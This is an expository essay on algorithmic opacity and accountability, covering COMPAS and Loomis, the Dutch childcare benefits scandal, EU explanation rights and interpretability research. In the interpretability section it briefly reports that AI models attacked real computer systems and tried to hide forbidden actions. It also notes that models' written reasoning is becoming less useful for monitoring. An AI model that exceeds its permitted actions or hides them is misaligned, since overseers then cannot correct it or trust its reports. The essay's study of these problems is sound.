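Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that affect how hard a model is to follow: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality. Suppose the invented lender used this score:

score = 600 − 20*m* + 3*y*

Here *m* is the number of missed payments and *y* is years in the current job. An applicant with two missed payments and five years in her job gets 600 − 40 + 15, or 575. The score is linear, so each missed payment lowers it by the same 20 points, and anyone who knows the effect of one can work out the effect of four.

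If the first missed payment lowered a credit score by 5 points, the second by 15 and the third by 60, the score would no longer be linear. It would still be monotonic, because the effect would always go in the same direction, and an applicant would know that missing another payment could only lower her score. The score would stop being monotonic if time in a job raised it for the first ten years and lowered it afterwards.

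In a continuous model, a small change in an input never makes the output jump. A score that added 40 points once income reached $30,000 would be discontinuous, and a pay rise of one dollar could decide whether an applicant gets the loan.

Dimensionality is the number of variables a model uses. People can graph a score against one or two variables, but not against forty. Variables may also interact, as when a missed payment counts for less if the applicant has held her job for years. Forty variables form 780 pairs that could interact, and groups of three could interact too.

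All four properties affect whether a person can simulate the model, which means working out in her head what output a given set of inputs will produce. Selbst and Barocas borrow this test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. They call a model inscrutable when it is too complex for people to simulate. They allow for partial simulation, in which someone knows how a few of the inputs affect the output but can't predict every case.

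Suppose the lender's model adds up the results of 500 branching rules, each with 64 possible end points. An analyst could trace one applicant through all 500 on paper, because each step is a simple comparison. But she could not say how a 10% rise in income would affect applicants in general, because that depends on 32,000 stored numbers and on everything else about each applicant.

Simulation is a weak standard, as Selbst and Barocas admit, since it requires no idea of why the model behaves as it does. It does not even guarantee that people will notice the model's errors. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe an experiment in which they and their colleagues asked people recruited online to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants had a model with either two features or eight, and only some could see how much weight each feature carried. Everyone saw the same apartments and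 the same predictions. Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what their model would predict. But seeing the weights made people worse at spotting and correcting the model's large mistakes, probably because they had too much to take in.

### Four hard cases

A landlords' association might score tenants in secret, giving 10 points for each year of rent paid on time and taking off 25 for each eviction. It could end the opacity by telling tenants that the score exists and giving them the scoring rules on a single sheet of paper. Neither programming lessons nor better tools for explaining complex models would help them. A tenant who starts paying on time to earn points has become more reliable, which weakens any objection that tenants would manipulate a published score. Selbst and Barocas think this sort of response probably should not count as gaming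 at all.

Suppose a city publishes the complete code of its housing benefit calculator. A claimant who thinks her payment is wrong can download all 12,000 lines and still not understand how it was calculated. Publishing more would not help her, but an adviser who reads code could, as could a web page where she enters her own figures and sees which rule reduced the payment. Once she understands the rules, she can argue about them, because legislators wrote them for reasons they could state.

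Large teams often patch programs together from older code and connect them to other programs, until even specialists struggle to follow them. There may also be too few specialists. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, where the material on more than 1,250 devices exceeds the capacity to review it.

An open-weight language model is one whose learned numbers anyone can download. If a model has 70 billion of them, reading one per second would take about 2,200 years, and the reader would learn almost nothing because each number means little on its own. Publishing the numbers lets researchers experiment on the model without asking permission, but they need methods for studying its internals to understand how it works. A company that cannot wait for such methods could use a simpler model.

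Wortman Vaughan and Wallach cite considerable evidence that simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones on many tasks, including some in criminal justice and healthcare. Some of these simple models are points systems that a decision-maker can memorise. But the lender that bought an assistant to read covering letters could not easily replace it with a points system, which cannot read them.

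The hardest case is a simple rule that works for unknown reasons. The law professor Paul Ohm, whom Selbst and Barocas quote, predicted that marketers would choose which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat for breakfast. An online shop might show boots to customers who mostly buy pears, and sandals to everyone else. The rule sells shoes, but nobody knows why. Disclosure, expertise and simplification would not help explain it, because the rule is already public and simple enough for anyone to apply.

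An unexplained correlation hardly matters when a system makes predictions about shoes, but it matters in lending. If a lender refused people who buy pears, an applicant would know exactly why she was refused but not whether the reason was sound, a coincidence or a proxy for her race. Kim would ask whether the relationship between buying pears and defaulting is causal. Selbst and Barocas reply that the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation, since mood, sleep and food may all contribute to a single act. Proof that pears cause default would make the predictions more reliable but would not make the rule easier to judge. Their case for documentation therefore begins with how the developers arrived at the rule and why they kept it.

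### What machine learning changes

Selbst and Barocas claim that only inscrutability and nonintuitiveness distinguish machine learning from other ways of making decisions. Their argument is convincing about secrecy and expertise, which cause problems in the landlords' score and the benefits calculator even though neither uses machine learning.

Yet their own evidence shows that inscrutability and nonintuitiveness are not new either. They cite a credit score that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months received 39 points. Those who had reached six months received 30, and those who had reached a year and a half received 27. The points did not return to 39 before seven and a half years. The score was nonlinear, nonmonotonic, discontinuous and multidimensional, and it is hard to see why someone who had just moved in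 should be a better risk than someone who had stayed for three years.

The difference is one of degree. A clerk with a printed table could apply Taylor's score in a minute. Machine learning can produce far more elaborate rules than any bureaucracy, and companies value it partly because it finds patterns that people would miss. As a result, it makes strange rules common, when they used to arise by accident.

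In 2018 Selbst and Barocas wrote that secrecy might become a special problem of machine learning if the technology required unusually large investments that firms then wanted to protect. That condition now looks met, because leading general-purpose models cost vastly more to develop than a points-based scoring system. This weakens the claim that secrecy is not a special problem of machine learning.

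Selbst and Barocas also set aside a form of inscrutability in which a model learns features that have no equivalent in human thought. They considered it less important because models used for decisions such as lending mostly relied on features chosen by experts, such as length of employment. But nobody chooses the features for a language model that reads CVs. The four properties describe how inputs combine to produce an output, so they are little help when nobody can name the inputs.

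### Loomis and the secret score

Secrecy was the central issue in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rates people from one to ten on three scales, and it rated Loomis as high risk on all three.

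The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer of COMPAS has also said he did not design it for sentencing. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in confinement and five more under supervision.

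Northpointe considered COMPAS a trade secret and would not reveal how the tool weighed the factors. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy and that using it therefore violated his right to due process. His expert witness added that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him unanimously. It reasoned that he could check the inputs, because the report listed 21 questions with their answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times. It also reasoned that he could dispute the resulting scores, and that he and the judge had seen the same report. Judges may consider COMPAS as long as the score is not the deciding factor, and the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

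The court did require future reports to warn that the company keeps the formula secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, in 2017.

Checking the inputs is useful because a wrong arrest count could add years to a defendant's sentence. But it can't reveal a badly chosen weight, and it is hard to dispute a "high" rating without knowing what would have made it "medium". Judges know from the warnings that they are missing information, but they still have to guess how much to discount the score.

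The secrecy also kept outsiders from learning whether COMPAS was opaque in any other way. Northpointe's guide indicated that the scores rested largely on criminal history. The formula could have been a short sum that a defence lawyer might have analysed in an afternoon, or too complex for anyone in the courtroom to understand.

### Kroll's objection

Outsiders learned something important about COMPAS without seeing the formula. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) explains that the gap follows mathematically from two facts: arrest rates in the county differed by race, and the designers wanted a given score to mean the same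 risk for everyone. That design choice looked technical, and its ethical importance became clear only when someone compared the scores with the outcomes.

Kroll, a computer scientist, argues that people can understand any system in two ways, however complicated its internals. They can measure its inputs, outputs and effects, and they can study its design, including what its makers wanted it to do, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested it. Kroll calls the idea of a purely inscrutable system a "category error" because it attributes to a machine something that people are responsible for. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is good enough for the job and must have had reasons, which others can demand to hear. Kroll calls deploying a system without such reasons "malpractice". On this view, opacity comes from power, because those who control a system can withhold their reasons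 from the people it affects.

Complexity is no excuse either, since aircraft are complex and their makers still give strong guarantees of safety. Kroll imagines a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers are more likely to repay. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a proper review should reject the model. That is plainly right if the model has a feature labelled "clothing". But if the model scores video interviews, reviewers have to suspect that clothing matters before they can test for it, and they might need to suspect a great many other things too.

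In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg accepts that developers can explain much about how they designed a tool and how people use it, and that these explanations serve many of the purposes of explanation. But she argues that inscrutability makes it harder to judge whether a tool will work in unusual cases or new situations, and harder for data scientists to work with subject experts. For example, a loan officer may know that payments missed during a hospital stay reveal little about an applicant, but the officer can warn the analysts only after seeing how the model treats those payments.

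The design of a neural network, the kind of model behind language models and many other AI systems, may not explain how the network turned out. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the difficulty of understanding a model's predictions from the difficulty of understanding the training that produced it. Small differences at the start of training can lead to very different results, as in complex natural processes. A developer could keep a perfect record of the data and the training program and still not know why the model turned out as it did.

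Kroll's argument is strongest as a point about responsibility and weaker as a claim about knowledge. A lender can't excuse a discriminatory model by saying that nobody understands it, because somebody chose to use it. But, as Kroll partly concedes, people who need information about a system's design for a review generally can't get it, and an audit is never guaranteed to uncover how the system works.

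### Looking inside general-purpose models

Both of Kroll's methods are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer did not build it for any one task and the company that gives it a task did not design it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to understand such models by studying their internal workings.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them repeatedly before it produces the next word. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, and for circuits, the connections through which some patterns produce others. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one such method. The researchers replace parts of a model with substitutes that imitate them but are easier to interpret, then trace how the pieces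 influence one another for a given prompt and draw the result as a graph.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) retells the best-known example, in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found groups of patterns related to Texas and to naming a capital. This is evidence that the model's computation passes through "Texas" on its way to "Austin" rather than simply retrieving a stored answer. The finding explains one answer to one question, but the graph describes a substitute model that only approximates the original, and the researchers had to group and label the patterns themselves.

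Most successes in mechanistic interpretability come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026). In a long task, a model's errors can build up over many steps, and their causes may be spread across many parts of the model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that existing methods partly explain processes simpler than the models' most advanced abilities.

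*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, reports that researchers who find a mechanism often can't tell whether it produces a behaviour alone or is one of several that do. Even when they know the mechanism, they may not be able to control the behaviour, and a fix that works on one model may fail on another. The survey still regards these as open challenges and sees no fundamental barrier.

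Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, is more optimistic. In a blog post, he argues that researchers have misread structures that only look tangled, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an *MIT Technology Review* article. One neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cats and cars, which seemed to make no sense. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. There is no agreed way to measure this percentage, but even a figure a thousand times higher would leave most of a model unexplained.

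Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain AI models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully. The team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as tracing why a model misbehaved. Lindsey attributes the change mainly to the urgency of that work. Anthropic's models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

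Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may make their answers easier to check. If the lender's assistant wrote that it rated an applicant's income as unsteady because she had no pay in March, a loan officer could check her bank statement. But a model can solve problems without writing down all the steps, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning may therefore reveal less as models improve.

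Anthropic is developing monitoring tools that examine a model's activations directly. Using them requires access to the model's internals. If the developer of the language model behind the lender's assistant keeps those internals private, neither the lender nor its vendor can check whether the missing pay in March was the real reason for the rating.

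## What accountability requires and how opacity obstructs it

If a lender cannot check why its software rated an applicant's income as unsteady, it can tell her little when she asks. Accountability depends on such explanations. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body that the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

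Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, was writing about the European Union and wanted a test that would show whether an official or agency was accountable. The body that judges the actor can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist, and the duty to answer to it can be informal. He included consequences because without them an actor merely supplies information. The consequences need not be fines. After allegations of nepotism, the European commissioner Edith Cresson had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, and the bad publicity also wrecked her career. The judging body may also leave the punishment to someone else. For example, an ombudsman often cannot enforce anything but can expose an agency's failings to a parliament that has the power to act.

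### Transparency, responsibility and liability

If the invented lender published all 32,000 stored numbers in its credit model, it would be more transparent, but nobody would be responsible for examining the numbers, and the lender would not have to reply to anyone who did. Bovens therefore treats open government as a prerequisite for accountability, not a form of it. But a supervisor can hold the lender to account by questioning it in private, without publishing anything.

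Accountability requires someone who is entitled to ask about a choice, whereas responsibility does not. The analyst who set the lender's cut-off at 10% is responsible for that choice even if nobody ever mentions it.

Legal liability is mainly about who pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse liability with responsibility. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) also separates liability from accountability. An accountable party steps forward to answer for a harm, and a liable party compensates the victim. A company can do one without the other. Under strict liability it may have to pay although it did nothing wrong, and it can settle a lawsuit without explaining anything.

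Bovens's definition does not specify who should answer to whom. Drawing on moral philosophy, Cooper and colleagues argue that people who caused harm through some fault of their own should almost always have to answer for it, and that the people they harmed, or their representatives, should be among those who can demand the answer. On this view, the lender owes an account to the applicant it wrongly refused as well as to its regulator.

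### How opacity removes each element

The applicant first has to know whom to ask. If the refusal letter does not mention the software that rated her income, she will not think to ask its vendor. Secrecy about a system's existence can thus hide the actor. It also makes any duty to answer useless, because nobody will invoke that duty for a system they have never heard of.

Secrecy about how a system works gives the actor grounds for refusing to answer. Northpointe relied on trade secrecy in the Loomis case. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) reports that US prosecutors have claimed government privilege to avoid disclosing algorithms they use against defendants. The US Supreme Court has held that the government may have to compensate companies if it discloses trade secrets they have given it. Yoo suggests that this could apply each time an agency hands over an algorithm under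 subpoena.

Explaining and justifying are different tasks, and different kinds of opacity prevent them. Inscrutability keeps the lender from explaining a result. The lender can easily explain a nonintuitive rule, like the one about pears, but has no way to justify it.

The body also needs enough expertise to ask useful questions. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) states in its subtitle that there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience. A judge who cannot read code may accept a poor answer because she doesn't know what to ask next.

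Even an expert can misjudge a model after reading its code. Yoo points out that the variables and their weights may not reveal biased training data or a proxy, and that seeing them can make a fair model look unfair if it uses race to correct for such a bias.

Opacity interferes least with the last element, consequences, because a court can fine a company for a model that nobody understands. But courts usually want to know who was at fault before they punish anyone. When they can't find out, the actor may escape the consequences, or they may fall on whoever was closest to the harm, whether or not that person was at fault.

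### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that people were ceasing to answer for harm done by computer systems, and she described four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have updated all four for machine learning.

Nissenbaum called the first barrier "many hands". No single person at a software company makes every decision. Separate teams write separate parts, the program relies on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds the people who define the problem, collect the data, choose a type of model, compare the trained versions and monitor the one they release. Many products also contain a model that many people at another company built. Suppose a developer never says clearly what its language model is suitable for, and a vendor uses it to rate incomes. If the ratings are wrong, each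 can plausibly blame the other. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a difficult but solvable technical problem.

The second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable, so that nobody has to answer for them. In 1996 this was often a transparent excuse, but it is more plausible now because every statistical model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, which means it misjudges about 600 of every 10,000 people it examines. Its developer can call every missed cancer an expected error. If accuracy then falls well below 94%, the developer can blame a bug. Both replies leave out that someone decided 94% was good enough and released the system.

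People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the death but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues treat Northpointe's response to evidence of racial bias in COMPAS, that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, as an example of such scapegoating. This criticism seems partly unfair, since the conflict is real. But Northpointe still chose one definition over the others, and it should have had to defend that choice.

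Developers can blame chance in the same way. Researchers have found that changing only the order of the training examples can make a surprising difference to how well a model detects tumours. A developer might blame this randomness for a missed tumour, even though the developer chose which trained version to sell.

The scapegoat can also be a person. Elish (2019) examined accidents involving automated systems and found that blame tended to fall on the human operators, who had limited knowledge and control, rather than on the automation. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The invented lender's overworked loan officer is in a similar position, because she officially makes every decision but cannot check the score.

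The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use terms of service, which customers accept with a click, to disclaim responsibility for them. A company may then cite trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out while denying liability in its contract for what they might have found. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for some harms produced by many hands. This would give the companies best placed to prevent the harm a reason to do so. Victims would get compensation without having to prove who was at fault, though they would not get an explanation.

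Removing opacity would not remove all four barriers, because a fully intelligible model could still come with a contract that disclaims all liability. But the barriers can be lowered. Computer scientists could have dismissed discrimination as one more unavoidable error, but Cooper and colleagues point out that many came to expect developers to find and correct it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

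The Netherlands reimburses working and studying parents for part of their childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a family may have to return some of the money. The tax authority, which runs the scheme, introduced a model in 2013 to find incorrect applications.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, drawing mainly on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and on parliamentary records. Its developers built it from past applications that staff had classified as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. The tax authority automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official. The model was also "self-learning", meaning it kept adjusting itself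 as new data arrived.

One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that using citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied, convincingly, that sorting people by whether they are Dutch is sorting them by nationality, even if the model treats all foreigners alike.

As soon as the model selected a family, the family's payments stopped. The official who reviewed the file could not see why the score was high, but could still label the parents as fraudsters. A missing signature or a late contribution to the nursery was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid, which could easily come to tens of thousands of euros. If parents with the fraud label owed more than €3,000, the authority classed them, without checking, as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence,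 and did not let them repay in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep reclaiming payments.

Parents lost jobs and homes, and some marriages broke down. Nobody knows exactly how many people the authority wrongly accused. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents and carers had come forward, and the government had compensated around 70,000 children. People with low incomes or an immigrant background suffered disproportionately.

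The model was only one cause of this. Amnesty calls it a "small but important" part of a scandal that also involved harsh laws, rigid officials and ignored warnings. Staff also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, which required only a database search.

Families did not know that a model had selected them, and they could not find out their scores or the risk factors. When they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the authority often did not reply. The model's complexity does not explain that silence, because officials who reject a form for a missing signature know what is missing. Inscrutability mattered more inside the authority, where the reviewing officials could not have explained the scores. Amnesty warns that with a self-learning system, eventually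 nobody may be able to explain them.

Data protection law gave the families little help. In 2021, Amnesty interpreted the right to information about a model's logic as covering only fully automated decisions. On that reading, parents whom the model approved automatically had the right, but those it sent to an official did not, because a human was involved.

Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. The scandal became public in 2018, but the Data Protection Authority did not establish that the model used nationality until July 2020. Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry that month. In December the committee reported that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and in January 2021 the entire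 cabinet resigned. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused.

This was accountability in Bovens's sense, because ministers had to explain themselves to a parliament that could question, judge and remove them. But it came years after the harm, and the ministers answered for the affair as a whole, so no family learned from this why it had received its score. Amnesty also objected that the compensation offered no redress for discrimination. The title of the journalist Jesse Frederik's account of the affair means "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators", which fairly describes the problem of many hands.

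### What a person can demand in the US and the EU

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to notify applicants they turn down, in what lawyers call adverse action notices. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, so that she can get a copy and dispute any mistakes.

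A notice giving the reasons a lender denied credit can help the applicant find errors. If it lists "missed payments" and she has never missed one, she knows where to look. But the lender only has to give the main reasons, usually no more than four, and does not have to explain how or why each one counted against her.

The 1980 credit score that gave fewer points to people who had lived at their address for longer shows how an accurate reason for refusal can mislead an applicant. Suppose she has been at her address for a year, which earns 30 points, and the lender gives "length of residence" as a reason for refusing her. She will probably assume that longer is better. If she waits six months and applies again, she will get only 27 points for residence.

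Selbst and Barocas argue that such laws deal almost entirely with inscrutability. A lender can comply by identifying the main factors in a decision, but that list may not help anyone judge whether the lender had a defensible basis for using them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also applies only to credit, so it gives Derek Mobley no right to know why employers that use Workday's software rejected him.

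The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many more kinds of decision. If a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects, the person concerned can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The limit to fully automated decisions was an obstacle for the Dutch families, but the EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted it more generously.

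The first important ruling, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The company gave the applicant the score and a general description of its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA did not have to disclose it. On this reasoning, the Dutch families would have a much better case today, since selection by the model was enough to stop their payments.

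In February 2025 the court decided what an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, though the company might meet it by saying how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

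The ruling deals sensibly with three kinds of opacity. A judge or regulator can look behind a claim of secrecy, customers without technical training don't have to decipher a formula, and a company with an inscrutable model can still report what would have changed the outcome. The ruling does less to address nonintuitiveness. Under it, the applicant who had been at her address for a year could learn that she would have got nine more points if she had moved in last month, but not why, or whether the lender had a good reason to score people that way.

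Both rulings leave room for dispute about how much human involvement takes a decision outside the GDPR's rule. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act avoids much of that dispute because it applies even when an official is involved. It gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision if they are seriously affected by it and it relies on certain high-risk systems, including some used for public benefits.

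### Ananny and Crawford's objection

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) reject two assumptions behind most demands to open up AI systems: that people who can see inside a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can govern it.

Knowledge brings control only if someone has the power to act on it. Ananny and Crawford point to data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have carried on despite repeated calls for openness. Exposure works by shaming organisations, and some can endure the shame. If nothing changes after a scandal, the public may become more cynical. The Dutch case supports their argument, since several official bodies criticised the benefits system years before the government acted.

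An organisation can also disclose so much that nobody finds what matters, for example by printing its records on hundreds of reams of paper. And transparency often leaves individuals to seek out information, interpret it and decide what to do. The rights in the GDPR have this weakness, since they help people who know that an automated decision has been made about them and have the time to pursue it. The Austrian customer, for example, had to go to court over a phone contract.

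Seeing inside a system also does not guarantee that anyone will understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as "gorillas" in 2015, the company's engineers had complete access to the software but could not say exactly where the problem was. Ananny and Crawford argue that people learn about complex systems by interacting with them as well as by looking inside.

More fundamentally, they argue that an algorithmic system includes the people and institutions around the code, and that investigators should examine all of it. Someone who inspected only the Dutch model would have found the citizenship factor but missed what caused much of the damage: the pressure to recover money, the officials who received scores without reasons, and the rule that treated a €3,000 debt as evidence of intent.

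The usual reply is that information is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Bovens says this about open government, and Selbst and Barocas say it about explanations of technical systems. Ananny and Crawford largely agree, since they accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. They add only that looking inside is sometimes unnecessary. ProPublica's study of COMPAS supports their claim, but its journalists still needed the scores and the arrest records.

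The Dutch parliament always had the power to remove a government, but for seven years it lacked confirmation that the model used nationality. Amnesty argues that more openness could have exposed the harm sooner. The timing of disclosure also matters because, as Ananny and Crawford note, even complete access to a changing system shows only its state at one moment. An investigator who wanted to know in 2020 why the model had selected a family in 2014 would have needed the 2014 version and someone who could explain why it included citizenship.

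## The argument for documenting developers' choices

If the developers of the Dutch benefits model had recorded why they included citizenship, investigators could have read their reasons years later. Selbst and Barocas argue that the law should require such records. They do not number their premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Courts and regulators need to judge whether the basis for a decision is acceptable. Seeing that basis is only a means to judging it.
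2. A description of a model's rules helps people judge those rules only when intuition tells them why the rules hold.
3. Machine learning is most valuable when it finds patterns that intuition would miss.
4. The reasons for the rules lie in people's choices about goals, data, features and use, and in the constraints they worked under. Nobody can read most of this off the model.
5. Developers can record their choices and show the records to someone who will evaluate them.

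If this is right, documentation lets people judge more systems. Selbst and Barocas want it in addition to explanations of the model, because a reviewer still has to know what the model does. The argument also depends on the reviewer being able to tell from the developers' reasons whether the result is acceptable. Selbst and Barocas concede that this will not always be possible.

### Why seeing the rules is not enough

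Some reasons for wanting an explanation are unrelated to judging a rule. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, a faceless bureaucracy makes decisions that the people affected can neither understand nor influence. This seems wrong whatever the bureaucracy decides. Research by Tom Tyler and others has found that people care so much about fair treatment that they may accept a proceeding even when they lose.

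An explanation can also help someone get a better result next time. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have altered a loan applicant's result, such as one fewer missed payment. Selbst and Barocas agree that this is useful, but such an explanation takes the lender's rule as given and leaves the applicant to adapt to it.

People usually judge a rule by asking whether it makes sense. This worked in a well-known experiment with a model that told wolves from huskies. The researchers used LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an input influenced an output, and found that the model relied on snow in the background. People can see that snow is not part of the animal, and can guess that wolves appear more often in snowy photographs. But the explanation would have sounded just as plausible with the animals swapped. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing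 their article they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and had to look it up.

The pneumonia model treated asthma as a good sign, and doctors could question this because they know how asthma affects breathing. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, they would have had little idea whether to keep the rule. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes a similar point about tools like LIME, which identify influential features but do not show whether the reasoning behind a prediction is defensible.

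Some legal scholars would presume against strange rules. Kim, for example, demands that a model make substantive sense, and she applies this demand to a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine a model that selects job applicants by their taste in music. If the employer cannot explain how musical taste is connected with job performance, Grimmelmann and Westreich would have the court presume that it is a proxy for membership in a protected group.

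Selbst and Barocas object that some unknown trait might influence both a person's taste in music and her work. The pattern would then be strange but legitimate, and the presumption would rule it out before anyone examined it. People can also accept a bad rule because it seems intuitive. An executive at the company behind the browser finding said that installing a browser showed that someone was "an informed consumer", which is plausible but doesn't prove that the rule is good.

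### What a model's rules leave out

A reviewer could not learn what a lender was trying to achieve just by reading its credit model's rules. A lender that wants to maximise profit will choose a different target variable from one that wants to avoid defaults. A lender that wants to find good borrowers whom banks overlook might also predict default, but it will pay for data about people whom traditional scores ignore.

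Before credit scores became common, lenders worked with borrowers throughout a loan to make sure they repaid it. A lender that went back to this would have higher costs and might have to charge interest rates that drove its customers away. That could be a good reason to rely on a score, but it would not appear in the score's formula.

The same model can also be used for different policies. In one of Selbst and Barocas's examples, a lender automatically rejects everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while a local credit union sends anyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender might use identical predictions to find people in neglected communities who will accept a high interest rate because they have few other offers. A regulator could condemn that lender without knowing anything about its model.

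Something similar happened in Chicago, where the police had a model that listed the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city sought funding for the project by saying it would offer these people more social services, but it only put them under surveillance.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve told banks to document their models. Selbst and Barocas think its guidance was too narrow because it dealt mostly with showing that a model's predictions were valid. They want developers to also record which goals they considered, what they could not afford to do, and how staff were supposed to use the output.

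### A lender that uses social media data

Selbst and Barocas test their proposal on a hypothetical lender whose model uses applicants' social media data. The data reliably predict default, though nobody can say why. Journalists discover that the model disproportionately rejects Black applicants, some of whom sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The court lets them claim disparate impact, so the lender must show a business necessity for using the model.

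If the court followed Kim or Grimmelmann and Westreich, the applicants' lawyer would put the lead engineer on the stand and ask what social media has to do with creditworthiness. The engineer could only answer that the two are correlated in the data, and the lender would lose. She could perhaps have made up a story, such as that people with bad credit tend to have friends with bad credit. Selbst and Barocas point out that this might have satisfied the court, even though she knew it could have little to do with the real reason.

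If the law required records, she could also explain why her team used social media data. The file might show that the team tested the model with and without the data. In an invented example, the model approves 60% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants without the data, a ratio of 0.60, and 60% and 45% with the data, a ratio of 0.75. A court that banned the data because nobody could explain them would make the disparity worse.

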